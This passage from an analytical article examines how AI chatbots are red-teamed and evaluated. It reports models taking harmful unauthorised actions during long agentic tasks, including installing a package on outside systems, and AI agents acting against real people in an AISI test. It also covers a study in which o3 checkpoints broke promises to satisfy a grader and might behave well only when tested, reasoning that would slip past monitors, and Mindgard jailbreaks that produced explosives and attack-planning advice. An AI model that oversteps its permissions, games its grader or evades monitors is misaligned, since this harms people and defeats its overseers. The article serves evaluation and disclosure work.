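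An enterprise attack test is not designed to find these problems, because they arose while the models were doing their assigned jobs, for 10 to 34 hours at a time, with nobody attacking them. The shop could look for a mild version by giving its chatbot a legitimate task with an obstacle, such as clearing a backlog of complaints while the refund system is down, and recording whether it breaks any rules, though it would be much harder to find out why.

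Anthropic's own safety audits before release also gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The assessment also found no single cause in the models' training. In a later re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about what these figures mean for the real world because the re-creation actually was a simulation.

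An ordinary security check might have prevented the damage. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended, and security testers routinely look for open connections. Such a check would have kept 15 systems from installing Mythos 5's package, though it would have revealed nothing about the model's reasoning.

The incidents also show a weakness in both kinds of testing. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. A judge that scores a chatbot mainly by what it writes could make a similar mistake.

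METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic has promised it broad access to records and employees, initially for eight weeks. The independent investigation matters because Anthropic is explaining the failure of its own product.

### A model that works for its grader

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things.

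Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training. One of their experiments worked as follows:

1. They made two copies of a saved version.
2. They trained the first copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences.
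3. They gave both copies tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.
4. They compared how often each copy broke its promise.

| What the model learned that the grader rewards | Promises broken, early version | Promises broken, late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

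The late version was far more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. The second row is the most troubling for anyone who buys tests. A tester who saw only those results would conclude that the late version was more honest, since it broke 9% of its promises and the other version broke 24%. But the late version would break nearly all of its promises if it had learned that the grader gave more weight to finished work.

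The researchers used training to instil these beliefs because a model that only reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may not believe it, or may recognise a test and choose the answer that looks good. Few enterprise testers could copy this method. The shop rents its model, so it usually cannot retrain two copies, and it has no access to versions from early in training.

The percentages do not describe the product that OpenAI released, because these versions of o3 came from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The invented documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, since both early copies broke fewer promises than before. But across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents set parties other than the grader against each other,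 the model's behaviour changed comparatively little during training.

Højmark and colleagues also studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Training it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The danger for the shop is that a chatbot could recognise Mindgard's test, behave well for the judge and treat real customers differently. The experiments do not establish that any commercial chatbot does this, but they are a reason to check records of real conversations as well as test scores.

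### Mindgard's reports of harmful answers

In May 2026 Mindgard published results that concerned safety more than any customer's business. According to Mindgard's *Claude eagerly offers instructions to make explosives used in terrorist attacks*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced such instructions during a long conversation. Mindgard had earlier reported a similar failure by the chatbot Grok. A day after the Claude report, Mindgard's *CNN investigation found eight of ten AI chatbots give school shooting planning* reported that Claude and Snapchat's chatbot had given advice on planning a school attack.

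CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had tested ten chatbots that March and found that only those two did not give such advice. Mindgard presented its own work as raising the number that did from eight to ten. But it had deliberately manipulated the last two chatbots, under what it calls "different adversarial conditions". A parent may care more about what a chatbot tells an angry teenager than about what it tells a professional red-teamer, and the combined total doesn't distinguish between them.

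The Claude report is good evidence that the failure can happen but poor evidence of how often, because it describes a single conversation of about 25 turns and gives no success rate or number of failed attempts. Even if Mindgard made only one attempt, it could have succeeded with a true success rate of just 5%. The second article also names the model as Sonnet 4.5 in one place and Sonnet 4.6 in another, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

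*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used hundreds of thousands of automated attempts, covering 7,826 harmful goals. Testing at this scale allows researchers to estimate a success rate, but it doesn't guarantee that every reported success is real or dangerous.

Mindgard did not measure how much danger the answers added. It calls the explosives instructions precise, but reports no check by a qualified expert and no comparison with what a search engine would turn up. AISI warns that, in its own results, a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since the information may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Anthropic's draft severity scale for hacking jailbreaks gives the lowest rating, "Informational", to any jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. The scale does not cover explosives, but the same reasoning applies to them.

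Mindgard anticipates this objection and replies that chatbots would be useful to criminals for the same reasons they are useful for ordinary tasks, because they are quick and personal. It adds that a chatbot, unlike a web page, may encourage the user. AISI has some evidence that models can help more than a search engine does. In one of its studies, non-experts who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable biology protocol as people who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the other group would have. Mindgard's reply is therefore plausible, but a result for a difficult laboratory task does not establish how much danger a different kind of answer adds.

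Mindgard also blames Claude's failure on passages in Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave. Mindgard did not test a version of Claude without those passages, and its own reports describe failures by other companies' chatbots. Anthropic's resampling experiments are a better example of how to test this kind of claim, because the researchers changed one thing and looked for an effect.

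Safety researchers also learned little from the report they did not already expect. AISI had announced five months earlier that it could break every system it tested, and that systems were often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. Mindgard could have added more by repeating the conversation 50 times, asking an expert to rate the answers without publishing them, and giving some volunteers a search engine for comparison.

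### Eighteen days' notice

Mindgard's timeline for the Claude report is short:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Mindgard finds the problem |
| 17 April | Mindgard emails Anthropic and receives a form reply about appealing against a banned account. It answers that the email concerns something else |
| 22 April | Mindgard tells Anthropic that it intends to publish |
| 5 May | Mindgard publishes |

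Mindgard took 69 days to report the problem to Anthropic, the only company that could retrain the model, and published 18 days later. That is shorter than either deadline in Mindgard's disclosure policy (30 and 90 days), although the policy lets Mindgard change the timetable. The delay in reporting makes it hard to explain the short deadline by the urgency of the danger.

Anthropic handled the report badly. Mindgard had used Anthropic's address for safety problems, and a company that presents itself as unusually careful should have had somebody read the message. Mindgard had received no further reply by 6 May. It says it followed up five times over two weeks, although its timeline lists only two messages after the first. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5, but it would not cover a report about explosives in an older model.

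Snap, Snapchat's owner, replied within a day. It accepted that the chatbot's behaviour "may not be ideal" but did not consider it a security vulnerability, and pointed to a notice warning users that the chatbot might give harmful answers. Mindgard reasonably objected that a warning does little to reduce the danger. Few companies' reporting policies explicitly accept jailbreaks, so Snap's decision is unsurprising. It also shows how security and safety work differ in practice, since a security team can close a report because no attacker has entered its systems, even when the model has said something dangerous.

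### Does commercial testing make AI safer?

Davies attributes the improvement in safeguards to engineering work, and thinks attackers and defenders develop together. If he is right, companies that sell attacks can help by giving engineers more failures to fix. Gray Swan, for example, trained its automated attacker partly on techniques from its public competitions, then used it to test an Anthropic model before release. But commercial secrecy limits the benefit, because an attack in Mindgard's private knowledge base does not help a developer that has never seen it.

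Enterprise testing also gives people practice in red-teaming. Anthropic was able to hire three outside companies to test one model, which would have been harder if nobody else paid for such work. But someone who is good at manipulating a chatbot may not be able to tell whether its answers about chemistry are correct. AISI uses subject experts for this reason, and a business that mostly tests chatbots that handle refunds has little need to employ them.

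Mindgard's third argument is that publishing failures puts pressure on vendors whose reporting systems do not work. The Cursor case supports this, since a fix arrived after seven months of mostly unanswered messages and a public article. The chatbot reports support it less, because Mindgard records no fix by Anthropic or Snap. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, favours working directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a system is in wide public use. That is clearly better when the developer cooperates, but publication may be the only pressure left when a developer answers a safety report with a form about banned accounts.

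Publicity can also distort the work, because a frightening screenshot attracts attention whether or not it would help a criminal. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic's proposed remedy is the severity scale. According to Quartz (2026), it is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily somebody could discover the technique. These are sensible criteria, and Mindgard's Claude report covers none of them well. But the companies writing the scale also sell AI, so they have an interest in classing embarrassing failures as harmless. An outside body such as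 AISI would be a more credible judge.

A related complaint is that commercial testers choose easy targets. Mindgard admits that it found Snapchat's chatbot much more cooperative than expected, and judging by AISI's figures, a tester can get a dramatic result in minutes by avoiding the best-defended subjects. Breaking a weak safeguard is little evidence of whether a strong one would protect against a biological attack. But many people use weakly defended chatbots, and Snapchat's users include children. AISI also found much less progress outside biology, so someone should test there.

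The most serious objection is that a good result may reassure people too much. A shop manager who sees that the chatbot resisted 10,000 attacks might let it issue larger refunds. Højmark and colleagues argue that it is impossible to tell from a high score whether a model is trustworthy or merely pursues high scores. Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that such testing neglects the plan behind a model also applies.

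In Mindgard's defence, it tells customers to expect some remaining risk and to keep testing. Safety testers miss things too. Anthropic's audits, for example, missed what Mythos 5 would do. Safety testers also face a danger that most enterprise testers do not. During one of AISI's routine hacking tests in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Both groups should report what they did not test as prominently as what they did. If the first page of the shop's report stated that nobody had tested refunds above £100, the manager would at least know that raising the limit required another test.
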